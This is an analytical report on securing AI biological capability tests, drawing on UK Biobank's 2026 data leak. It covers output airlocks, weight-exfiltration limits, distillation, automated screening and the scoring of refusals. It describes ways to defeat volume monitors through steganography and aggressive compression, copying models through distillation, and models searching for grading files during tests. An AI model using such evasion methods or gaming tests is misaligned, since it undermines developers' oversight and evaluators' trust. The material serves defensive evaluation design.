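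A few facts can be enough to single out one person in a large file. In a hypothetical file on 400,000 people, half of them women, with births spread evenly over 30 years, about 556 women would share each month and year of birth. If each had one operation on a random day within a ten-year period, the chance that a particular woman was the only one in her group with that operation date would be (1 − 1/3,650)⁵⁵⁵, or about 86%. Real records are less evenly spread, but they also contain many more details.

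The committee acknowledges that identification is possible but calls it unlikely, and expresses the absence of known cases as a rate of less than one in 500,000 over 14 years. That figure counts only the cases UK Biobank has heard about, and someone who privately looked up a neighbour's diagnosis would have no reason to report it. The committee says that research on the risk lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" and recommends commissioning more. Rocher and Morley are more convincing about what the data make possible, but nobody in the dispute has produced a case in which a stranger identified a volunteer and did harm.

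### Closing and reopening the platform

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, at the government's request, and ended all analyses running on it. The executive had taken a week to inform the full board, which the committee judged too slow. UK Biobank began emailing volunteers on 28 April and sending letters on 1 May, so many people learned about the sale from the news. By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom the charity could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed.

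The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. The committee said the charity should report incidents to a board committee within 24 hours and be able to contact every volunteer on the same day. It should also commission an outside security review and set up its own team to look for misuse. The committee also called for a review of the whole process by which researchers get access, including whether to toughen sanctions, and for a reassessment of how much risk the board will accept.

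The other recommendations deal with the data directly. UK Biobank should put an airlock on the platform, get researchers to delete old downloads and audit whether they have, and work with similar studies to commission research on how participants could be identified. That research should also cover AI models trained on participants' records.

On 2 July the government issued guidance for the holders of human genomic data that it funds. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) covers how they should decide on applications, how approved users should access the data, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. The Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethics of health research, says in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) that major holders should use secure data environments, control international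 access and base their security on the Five Safes. UK Biobank had already said before the leak that it followed the Five Safes, so the effect of the guidance will depend on whether someone independent checks each control.

Reopening has taken much longer than the charity expected. It first told researchers that the platform would return in early May. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) set out a later plan to readmit them in stages from September and extend every project by six months. At first they would be able to analyse data but not download results. Later in the year, staff would start checking a limited number of outputs by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Under the committee's more detailed timetable, suppliers would complete the automated checker between April and June 2027.

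UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* explains that the reopening also depended on outside experts confirming that the platform was secure, and on approval from the bodies that supply health records. Researchers and their institutions had to complete their training and annual reports and delete data from finished projects. UK Biobank also planned to block uploads from untrusted sources.

In mid-September researchers were still asking when they could return. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had cleared the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for official approval, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, mentions a staged reopening but gives no date for renewed access. UK Biobank aims to resume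 accepting applications for new projects in late 2026.

### Enclaves that do check outputs

At Our Future Health, another large British health study, trained reviewers check every file that researchers want to take out for anything beyond research findings, according to the study's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*. A reviewer who opened an exported table would probably notice if it had one row for each participant. This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks like UK Biobank's, but it doesn't give a breach rate. A fair comparison of enclaves would require knowing how many leaks each enclave's operators had found, how many files they had released and how hard they had looked for leaks.

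Without that information, the absence of known leaks is only weak evidence that none occurred. UK Biobank used automated searches and a contractor to look for exposed data, but neither had flagged any of the listings. The committee's risk expert concluded that without the anonymous email, the charity might never have known about them. An enclave that had three leaks, with a one-in-five chance of discovering each, would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of discovering none of them.

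Outsiders also brought to light an earlier incident at UK Biobank, involving a file of feedback forms from the charity's website, not its research platform. A volunteer warned the charity in January 2020 that their email address might have been exposed, according to UK Biobank's *Report for the ICO*. The charity took the file down only in June, after a bioinformatics provider found it through Google. The charity's web logs covered only the previous 14 days, so it couldn't tell how many people had opened the file.

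Output checks can also fail without anyone breaking a rule. For example, records were rebuilt from the 2010 US census tables. Counting breaches would not have revealed this weakness, because the Census Bureau had released every table on purpose.

### The same failures in an AI test

Account sharing would be easier to prevent in a biological AI test than at UK Biobank, because far fewer people need access. A host could admit a dozen named testers and check their identity at the start of each session. For a model with its safeguards off, it could require them to work in a supervised room. UK Biobank has added multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, but that would not be enough for an AI test because a tester who lends a colleague a password can pass on the code too. Short deadlines would increase the temptation to share accounts,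 since a rushed team may want help from someone who hasn't been approved.

UK Biobank's block on original files would fail in an AI test for the same reason. Blocking the original test questions and model weights would still let someone take out a transcript that quotes the questions or a retrained copy of the model. The enclave needs to control everything that leaves, whatever its name and whoever created it.

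An enclave would not protect copies that already exist outside it. An evaluator may have sent the same questions through a developer's ordinary interface, and testers may have transcripts from earlier projects on their laptops. Evaluators can replace exposed questions with new ones, an advantage over health researchers, whose volunteers can't get new medical histories. But new questions don't make a leaked hazardous answer less dangerous, and a developer can't recall stolen weights.

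Sanctions come too late to undo a leak. UK Biobank banned hospitals after their data had appeared for sale. The threat of a ban might deter a professional evaluator who depends on access to models, but it would do little to deter someone planning an attack. It also works only if the host can trace the leak. Evaluators could adapt UK Biobank's use of coded identifiers by wording the same questions slightly differently for each developer, so that a leaked copy would reveal its source. They still might not find the person responsible. The identifiers in the second Xianyu listing led UK Biobank to two projects in different cities, but not to whoever had taken the data.

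## Checking what leaves a biological capability test

A file from a biological capability test can satisfy every rule for a census table and still be dangerous. Suppose a model with its safeguards off writes a paragraph of practical advice on growing a pathogen, and the evaluator asks to take it out through the airlock. A checker trained in statistical disclosure control would count the people the paragraph describes and find none. The paragraph might also draw on millions of documents, with no single one dominating, which would easily meet a minimum of ten sources.

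Minimum counts protect people by hiding them in a group, but a paragraph of test output can be dangerous because of the instructions it contains. A checker can judge that danger only by understanding the biology. Minimum counts are still useful for scores, so a host needs different rules for different kinds of output.

### A rule for each output

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding a biosecurity check to the privacy check at an enclave's airlock. It would block dangerous genetic sequences, protocols that someone could follow and advice on optimising a pathogen. It would let out aggregate figures, as well as vetted summaries that nobody could act on. The proposal is for researchers who train models on pathogen data. The table is a synthesis that applies the same approach to six outputs of a capability test.

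| Output | What it could reveal | Who can check it | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | The model's overall level; a single result, if someone compares two scores | Anyone with a record of past releases | Release it rounded, for a fixed set of questions |
| Per-question results | Which tasks the model can do, and what a developer could train on | The evaluator, who knows the questions | Release only by broad topic, with at least ten questions in each |
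| Transcripts | Hazardous advice, the questions and the model's reasoning | A biologist whom both sides accept | Keep inside; release short passages after expert review |
| Error logs | Fragments of questions, answers or the developer's code | Engineers from both sides | Release codes from a fixed list, never free text |
| Measurements of internals | The model's design, and possibly the questions | The developer for the design, the evaluator for the questions | Release only summary figures agreed before the run |
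| Retrained weights | Everything the retrained model can do | Nobody, by reading them | Never release; delete after the test |

Comparing two total scores can reveal a model's result on a single question. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model got 122 out of 200 questions right, then withdraws a faulty question and reports 121 out of 199. The difference shows that the model had answered the withdrawn question correctly. This matters if readers know which question the evaluator withdrew, because a question may test a single hazardous step. Someone who could request scores on enough overlapping sets of questions could work out every result.

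Rounding to whole percentages solves this case, because 122 out of 200, 121 out of 199 and 122 out of 199 all round to 61%. Differential privacy would also work better here than for a small firm's payroll, because one question can change the number of correct answers by at most one. At ε = 1, the host would add noise that shifts the count by an average of one question, or half a percentage point on a 200-question test. The sampling error on such a test can exceed three points, so the noise would reduce accuracy only slightly.

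Grouping results by topic doesn't hide individual results when the model gets every question in a group right, because a perfect score reveals them all. Perfect scores will become more common as models improve. The host could report all scores of 90% and above as "90% or more", so that for a ten-question topic, readers can't tell whether the model missed a question.

Transcripts carry the most risk because they combine the evaluator's questions with answers that the developer's filters would normally block. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) publishes findings from a test run with OpenAI's biological content filters off. The test transcripts may contain text that the filters would have kept from customers.

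Error logs can accidentally include text from a test question, but if each entry is limited to one of 16 fixed error codes, it can reveal at most four bits of information. An engineer who needs the full log could read it on a screen inside the enclave.

Measurements of a model's internals vary greatly in size and risk. Tlaie and Farrell list many techniques, from probes that test what a model's activations represent to steering vectors, which are directions in the internals that change how the model behaves. A probe may produce a single accuracy figure. Raw activations are much larger. A layer 8,000 numbers wide, at two bytes each, produces 16 KB for every word or part of a word that the model processes. A steering vector for that layer is also only 16 KB, but anyone running an open model could use it to alter the model's behaviour. Because small files can still be dangerous, the agreement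 between the two sides should name the exact figures that may leave.

No rule can make retrained weights safe to release. Data enclave staff test trained models by running simulated attacks on them. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* describes giving the simulated attackers more knowledge than a real one would have, so that staff can estimate the worst case. These attacks measure how much a model reveals about its training records, but they would not show whether it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

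The ban has to cover partial copies too. Developers often retrain a model by adding a small set of numbers, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a typical adapter stores 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. At that ratio, an adapter for a model of seven billion parameters would be about 56 MB. If the original model is public, anyone with the adapter can recreate the retrained model. A host that blocked only complete sets of weights would repeat UK Biobank's mistake with altered files.

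### What a limit on volume protects

The weights of a large model are hard to steal partly because they are so big. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB. If an enclave lets out no more than 10 MB a day, exporting the whole model would take about 274 years. But a 2,000-word text takes up only about 12 KB, so more than 800 such texts could leave every day without breaking the limit.

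In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. Unusual traffic can alert staff to a theft in progress, which they can then block. The company hopes to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

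A test enclave can set a far lower limit on outgoing data than a public service can. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies that serve models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. A test with 280 answers of 2,000 characters each would produce about half a megabyte.

An attacker who controls the server of a public service can hide pieces of the model's weights in its heavy traffic, inside answers that look ordinary. The 2025 paper proposes catching this by rechecking answers on a separate server. A model's choice of each word depends on its weights, the text so far and a random number, so the second server can calculate which word the model should have chosen and flag answers that deviate too much. Small differences between chips still leave some room for hidden data. On an open model with 30 billion parameters,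 the check cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5%. For a 1 TB model on a busy service, this would increase the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200. In a double-blind test, the second server would also have to be inside the enclave, because it needs to read the questions.

Compression weakens any limit on how much data can leave. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can accept weights that need repair before use. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then repaired it with further training. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 274 years would shrink to about 39.

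Results for other models are less clear. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits, though the researchers gave it much less repair training. They also found signs that a 70-billion-parameter model could be compressed to 0.1 bits, which would cut the 274 years to less than four. But they checked only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked afterwards.

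Delay helps because a slow theft gives defenders more chances to notice. Let *M* be the size of the weights, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the data each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts the thief controls and *s* the share of that data that can carry hidden content. Brown and colleagues calculate the number of days the theft takes as

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

If defenders have a chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Stealing the weights of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model through a text-only public service would take an estimated 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression, assuming the thief uses 200,000 compromised accounts. At a 0.1% daily chance of detection, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. A test enclave has only one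 evaluator, so stealing the weights this way would take much longer.

Limits on volume do far less to protect knowledge. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. At that rate, the 2,000-word text would take about 1 KB at most.

They also tested how much a model can help with ten bits of information. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its own answer. The larger Claude Opus answered them, and Haiku tried again. Of the problems that only the larger models could solve at first, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

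Much of this improvement came from Haiku checking its own work, since it did about as well on several of the easier benchmarks when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Haiku recovered 6.5% of the problems by itself, 7.9% with answers from Opus, and 13.1% when Opus also wrote the questions. The evidence that ten bits can carry expert knowledge is modest, because Opus could see the correct solutions while answering and none of the benchmarks was about dangerous biology. But a limit tight enough to rule out this kind of help would leave room for little more than a total score, which already carries nearly eight bits if it is out of 200.

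### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can copy part of what a model does without access to its weights by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single prompt could look harmless, but the large number of similar prompts aimed at the same few skills revealed the campaigns.

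An evaluator who asks 280 biology questions ten times each collects 2,800 answers, less than 2% of the number in the smallest distillation campaign that Anthropic describes. That is probably too few to copy a leading model's general abilities, but the evaluator may get more informative outputs than an ordinary customer does. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists reasoning traces, probabilities and detailed answers as outputs that help competitors copy a model, and a thorough evaluator may want all three.

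Withholding a model's full reasoning may not stop an attacker from copying its abilities. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies tested the copied model too soon, straight after distillation. A real attacker could train it further by rewarding correct answers. When the researchers did this, data easily obtained from current services improved the copy's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the model's full hidden reasoning. They conclude that a defence probably fails if the released text lets an attacker reconstruct even an approximate version of the reasoning. A host should therefore be wary of releasing detailed summaries in place of the original reasoning.

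Output scores can reveal part of the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed how to recover a model's final layer from the scores it gives to possible next words. Simpler models are easier to copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes 2016 research showing that a moderate number of queries was enough to copy decision trees and small neural networks closely. An evaluator could also copy a small biological model that gives each sequence a single score, especially if they can send it thousands of sequences.

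For biosecurity, the greater worry is that someone copies one narrow skill. Correct answers to hazardous questions can be used to train another model, and Maiwald and colleagues found that a little further training restored capabilities that filtering had removed from protein models. Nobody seems to have measured how many transcripts it would take to do the same for a general language model. Until someone does, it would be sensible to guard a collection of transcripts as carefully as hazardous training data.

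Developers usually detect copying by looking at the prompts, which they can't do in a double-blind test. The two sides could instead agree before the run on how many questions and repeats to allow, and write these limits into the approved code.

### Reviewers who remember what they read

OpenSAFELY could train more than 40 people to check tables because the rules are mostly about numbers. But few people could decide whether a passage about laboratory work gives real help to someone planning an attack, because the reviewer has to know which details are already in textbooks, which are wrong and which would save an attacker months.

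Rules can make this judgement more consistent. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise research oversight that asks non-experts to apply vague standards, such as whether a result is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. For access to pathogen data, they want objective rules, a guaranteed response time and a neutral body to hear appeals. An airlock for AI tests needs these too, because a developer's reviewer could call a passage hazardous when it is only embarrassing, while an evaluator's reviewer has an incentive to release evidence for a striking finding.

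Human reviewers can judge the same answer differently on a second reading. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled whether models had given harmful answers on various subjects, and software then judged the same answers. The two disagreed on 84 of them. Reviewers reread those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and reversed 18 of the original human labels. The disputed answers were probably harder to judge than average, but they are also the kind that an airlock would send to a person.

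A reviewer who reads a hazardous answer still knows it after leaving the enclave. Rotating pairs of checkers, as Griffiths and colleagues recommend for data enclaves, would therefore expose more people to the material. Splitting a transcript among several reviewers would limit what each one learns, but they might all miss that harmless-looking pieces add up to something dangerous.

A small, stable team is probably the better compromise for reading transcripts from models with their safeguards off. Its members would need vetting at least as strict as the evaluators', and the host should log which passages each member opens. If code marks multiple-choice answers inside the enclave, no person needs to read them.

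Limiting how much reviewers read also saves time. At ten minutes each, 2,800 answers would take one person about 467 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks, and having a second person review them all would double the total hours. Outside evaluators often have less than four weeks for the whole test. Reviewers could read only the passages the evaluator asks to release, plus a sample of the rest to check that the grading is sound.

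### How well software screens answers

Software could reduce the workload and the exposure, but its measured error rates are too high to let it approve releases alone. The automated judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 20 of 60 harmful answers about biology (33%, confidence interval 23% to 46%). It wrongly flagged none of 20 harmless answers, but with so few examples the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16%. If an evaluator asked to release 1,000 passages and 50 were dangerous, a screener that missed a third of the dangerous ones would release about 17 of them.

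The true miss rate could be higher, because reviewers rechecked only the answers on which the software and the first human label disagreed. The figures therefore exclude any harmful answer that both missed.

Results vary even more when general language models screen biological designs. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave five models stand-ins for toxins and harmless items, and recorded which items they flagged. The counts leave out items on which a model declined to give a verdict or returned an error.

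| Model | Toxin stand-ins caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 0 of 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 29 | 0 of 82 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 54 of 69 | 12 of 66 |

The missing items matter because an airlock could hold back everything the model did not clear. If all five models received the same 100 toxin stand-ins and 100 harmless items, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no verdict on 71 of the stand-ins. An airlock using this rule would have stopped 82 of the 100 stand-ins, along with 18 of the harmless items. That is a much better screen than the 38% in the table suggests, but 18 stand-ins would still have got through, and a person would have had to check everything held back.

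Software can spot refusals fairly reliably if it is trained for the task. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 answers from 32 models and agreed on 90.5% of them. A trained model agreed with their final labels almost as closely as they had agreed with each other. A simple search for phrases such as "I cannot" missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined less directly. A trained model could help evaluators count refusals without reading transcripts, but the count wouldn't measure hazard, since an answer that declines one request may still include a dangerous detail.

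The developer's own filters are another option. Anthropic uses classifiers that check its models' inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of information about weapons, though it acknowledges that they sometimes block legitimate requests. A developer that turns such filters off for a test could instead run them on the files waiting at the airlock. The filters would have to run inside the enclave without sending records back to the developer, because the files may contain the evaluator's questions.

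With error rates like these, the host should let software block files but not release them. Using two different screeners would help. If each independently missed a third of harmful passages, only a ninth would get past both, but models trained on similar text may overlook the same passages, so more could get through. Hosts could measure this by mixing in passages whose hazard level experts have already agreed on, and could publish how many each screener misses.

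### From sealed transcripts to public scores

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from biological tests into what developers can publish, what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private. For example, high-level findings are usually public, while specific vulnerabilities go only to those who need to know. The tiers reflect discussions among AI developers, who have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep information private. They can be applied only if someone has already read the material and can sort it.

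An enclave needs additional levels for material that few people, or none, should read. The table below combines the Forum's tiers, the rules of data enclaves and the limits described above into a scheme that no host has tried.

| Level | What it contains | Who can read it | Condition for release to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Full transcripts, full error logs, raw measurements of internals | Nobody, unless both sides agree to open the record | Automatic encryption at the end of the run |
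| Reading room | Selected passages, per-question results | Named reviewers and evaluators, on a screen inside the enclave | A stated reason and a log of each viewing |
| Private report | Specific weaknesses of the model, without the hazardous text | Staff who can fix them and, where appropriate, a government body | Approval from two biological experts |
| Trusted experts | Scores by topic, detailed methods | Vetted researchers and other evaluators | At least ten questions per topic and a comparison with earlier releases |
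| Public | Total score with its margin of error, broad description of the test | Anyone | Rounding, a fixed question set and a final check by both sides |

Retrained weights are not assigned a level because the host deletes them. Everything else starts sealed and moves down the table only when someone asks for it and a reviewer agrees. This is stricter than AVERI's Gemini pilot, in which the evaluator's own staff read the outputs.

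The right level of disclosure can depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum advises against publicly naming the tested model if the findings point attackers to an exploitable weakness. It suggests developers could share the weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This approach works for a fault in a filter but not for a hazardous answer, which remains useful to an attacker after the developer has fixed the model that produced it.

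Some experts consulted by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to see evidence for such a claim, and wrong answers are usually safer to show than correct ones. Test transcripts would still reveal the questions, so the evaluator might have to retire any questions used as evidence.

Deleting the transcripts immediately would be safer than sealing them, but it would make some mistakes impossible to find. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents months after the test, while collecting old transcripts. Evaluators may also need the record if a developer disputes a score. The host could split the decryption key so that neither side can open the record alone, and set a date for destroying the record. Choosing that date is difficult because the record may be needed as long as the model is in use, and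 its hazardous answers will not become safer.

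## Reporting results that outsiders can trust

Sealing transcripts keeps hazardous text from the public, but it leaves readers of the published report with little besides a score. A score of 61% could mean that the model knows a lot of virology, that the questions were easy or that the grading was lenient. The report should describe the test well enough for readers to tell which, without helping an attacker. Brundage and colleagues call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

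### The STREAM standard

Much of what a reader needs to know about a test isn't hazardous. The fullest list of what readers need is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a developer should report |
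|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, which scores would count for or against it, and a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, origin of the answer key, who or what graded, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
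| Baseline | 5 | Number, qualifications and scores of human experts, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected near-term progress, time allowed for interpretation before release, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. The information has to be in the developer's own report, so a link to the paper that introduced the benchmark earns no credit.

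McCaslin and colleagues want developers to decide what a score means before they see it. In their hypothetical example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, while a higher score is weak evidence that it has the skill, so more testing is needed.

A developer can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. It can also black out parts of the sample question. The reader might then learn that a good answer takes about 600 words of laboratory steps, but not which pathogen the question concerns. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework, instead sorts biology tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use skills, and private ones on work that maps directly to harmful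 agents or stand-ins for them. A reader can see how close each test comes to real harm without seeing a question.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could get a full score for clearly describing a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The third party's statement is also less reliable if the third party had limited access. After a double-blind test, it might be vouching for answers that it hasn't read either.

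### What developers have disclosed

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators applied the standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before it existed (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met by at least one report, eight of them in full and eight only in part. No report met the other seven.

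These totals combine the best of all three reports, so they make each one look better than it is. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met five of 19. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation or said which results would have changed its conclusion.

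One omission hid progress between two OpenAI models. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later published a harder, recommended version that requires the model to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. Nobody appears to have published a similar assessment of the 2026 reports.

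Epoch AI had found larger gaps when it reviewed eight companies in June 2025. It found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Anthropic disclosed the most, but even its report was hard to interpret. In one trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. The report didn't explain what range the scores could take, though doing so would hardly have helped an attacker.

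The review also found that models were close to the ceiling on two of the three most common public benchmarks. Models have since far outscored experts on the third, the Virology Capabilities Test. Newer tests have replaced many of those Epoch AI examined, but some already distinguish poorly between the best models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models. All 13 beat the expert reference score of 31% on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other. The best model scored 47.9% on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, which leaves more room for improvement.

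Beam's developer reports the number of questions, the scoring rule, the limits on computing and the main weaknesses of each test, and it ran every automated benchmark three times. On these points, its report is much more useful than most from spring 2025.

### When nobody reads the answers

Even a complete report can mislead if the test went wrong. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which the evaluator receives only aggregate results, although AVERI's staff read the model's outputs in the Gemini pilot. If nobody reads the outputs, a fault in the test can be mistaken for a property of the model.

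Beam's developer caught such a fault. The instructions used a placeholder beginning with a dollar sign to show models where to write their answers. Some models copied the sign, and the grading software treated their answers as missing. The developer removed the sign before grading. In a sealed test, those models would have scored lower, and a reader could have mistaken the formatting error for a lack of biological knowledge.

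AI agents can fail tests in more ways. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites research in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks. Adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%.

Hidden faults can also raise scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with one benchmark had some of the test's examples in its instructions, which log analysis revealed after the evaluation had finished. In the Beam tests, several models looked for files about how they would be graded. They found nothing useful, but the developer knew this only because it had examined the models' actions.

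According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences by using simple features such as sequence length. Reading the output may not reveal this shortcut, because a biological design model may return only a number. The evaluator can check for it by running a crude statistical program on the same test. If the program does nearly as well as the model, a high score is poor evidence of biological skill.

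**Errors in automatic grading** can also go unnoticed, because they can nearly cancel out in one model's score while badly distorting another's. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. The grader rejects 12 correct answers and accepts 16 wrong ones, so it reports 124 correct, or 62%. This is close to the true 60%, even though 28 answers were misgraded. For a weaker model with 40 correct answers, the same grader would reject four correct answers and accept 32 wrong ones, reporting 34% instead of 20%.

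McCaslin and colleagues also cite evidence that automatic graders can recognise and favour models from their own family. Beam's developer graded answers to World-Class Biology by a majority vote of three models, and versions of all three were also among the models it compared. Voting limits any one grader's influence but may not remove the bias.

### Thirty refusals in 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 110 of 200 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses 30. Its score depends on how the evaluator counts the refusals.

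| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 110 ÷ 200 | 55% |
| Leave them out | 110 ÷ 170 | 65% |
| Assume the model knew every answer | 140 ÷ 200 | 70% |

Under the 60% threshold in STREAM's example, the first method would give strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, and the second would call for more testing.

If a test for dangerous knowledge counts refusals as wrong, a model that can answer but refuses will look incapable, even though an attacker who got around its safeguards could still obtain the answers. The rule makes sense in an ordinary exam. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, uses it so that every model faces the same questions and none can improve its score by skipping hard ones. In a test for dangerous knowledge the incentive is reversed, because a lower score is more reassuring.

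Leaving refusals out means assuming that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. This assumption is often doubtful, because models don't refuse at random. In *BioFirewall*'s screening trial, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless items. If the 30 refused questions were also the hardest, and the model would have got only 12 right, its score on the full test would have been 61%.

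How refusals are counted can reverse a ranking. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave four models 1,273 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of them. It came last with 79.7% when the researchers counted refusals as wrong, and first with 96.6% when they left them out. If it had answered every question, its score would have been between 79.7%, with all 222 wrong, and 97.2%, with all 222 right.

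Fable 5's first place is less certain than it sounds, because GPT-5 scored 96.0%, which is within the margin of error, and answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them answered would be fairer. Neither method works when a model refuses almost everything. On a test of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and left six usable answers.

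Answers may be missing because of timeouts as well as refusals. Beam made 30 attempts at a set of DNA design tasks. It passed 23, failed four, refused one and ran out of time on two. The developer left out the two timeouts and reported a pass rate of 82.1%. Counting all 30 attempts would give 76.7%, and leaving out both the timeouts and the refusal would give 85.2%. Because the developer published the counts, readers can calculate any of these figures.

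*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) separates refusals by the model from blocks by the company's filters and from technical errors. This matters because a filter can block an answer the model would have given. What counts as a refusal can still change, even within one study. *RefusalBench* (2026) counted failures to respond as refusals in its main analysis but not in a later one, where errors by the automatic judges affected the results.

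For a sealed test, the host could release separate totals for correct answers, wrong answers, refusals and technical failures. For 200 questions, these four totals carry about 20 bits of information, compared with nearly eight for a single total score. The extra risk is small, and the result is much clearer. Software inside the enclave would have to count the refusals, and it might miss cases where a model deliberately gives a poor answer instead of declining.

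### Checking answers that few people may see

Evaluators can look for these faults without opening every transcript to both sides. The table compares four ways to do so.

| Remedy | What it catches best | What it can miss | Who reads hazardous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator alone reads the transcripts | Broken questions, disguised refusals, grading errors | The evaluator's own bias | Several of the evaluator's staff |
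| A cleared third person reads a sample | Faults that affect many answers | A fault in a single question | One or two outsiders |
| Control questions with known answers | Faults in the software or grader | Refusals that only hazardous questions trigger | Nobody |
| A second team repeats the test | Mistakes in the first team's set-up | Flaws in questions both teams use | Nobody, unless the second team reads its transcripts |

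Having the evaluator read everything is the most thorough option because its staff know what each question was meant to test. But the developer has to accept their account of answers it can't see. If the transcripts include the model's reasoning, the developer also has to let the evaluator's staff read material that could help a competitor.

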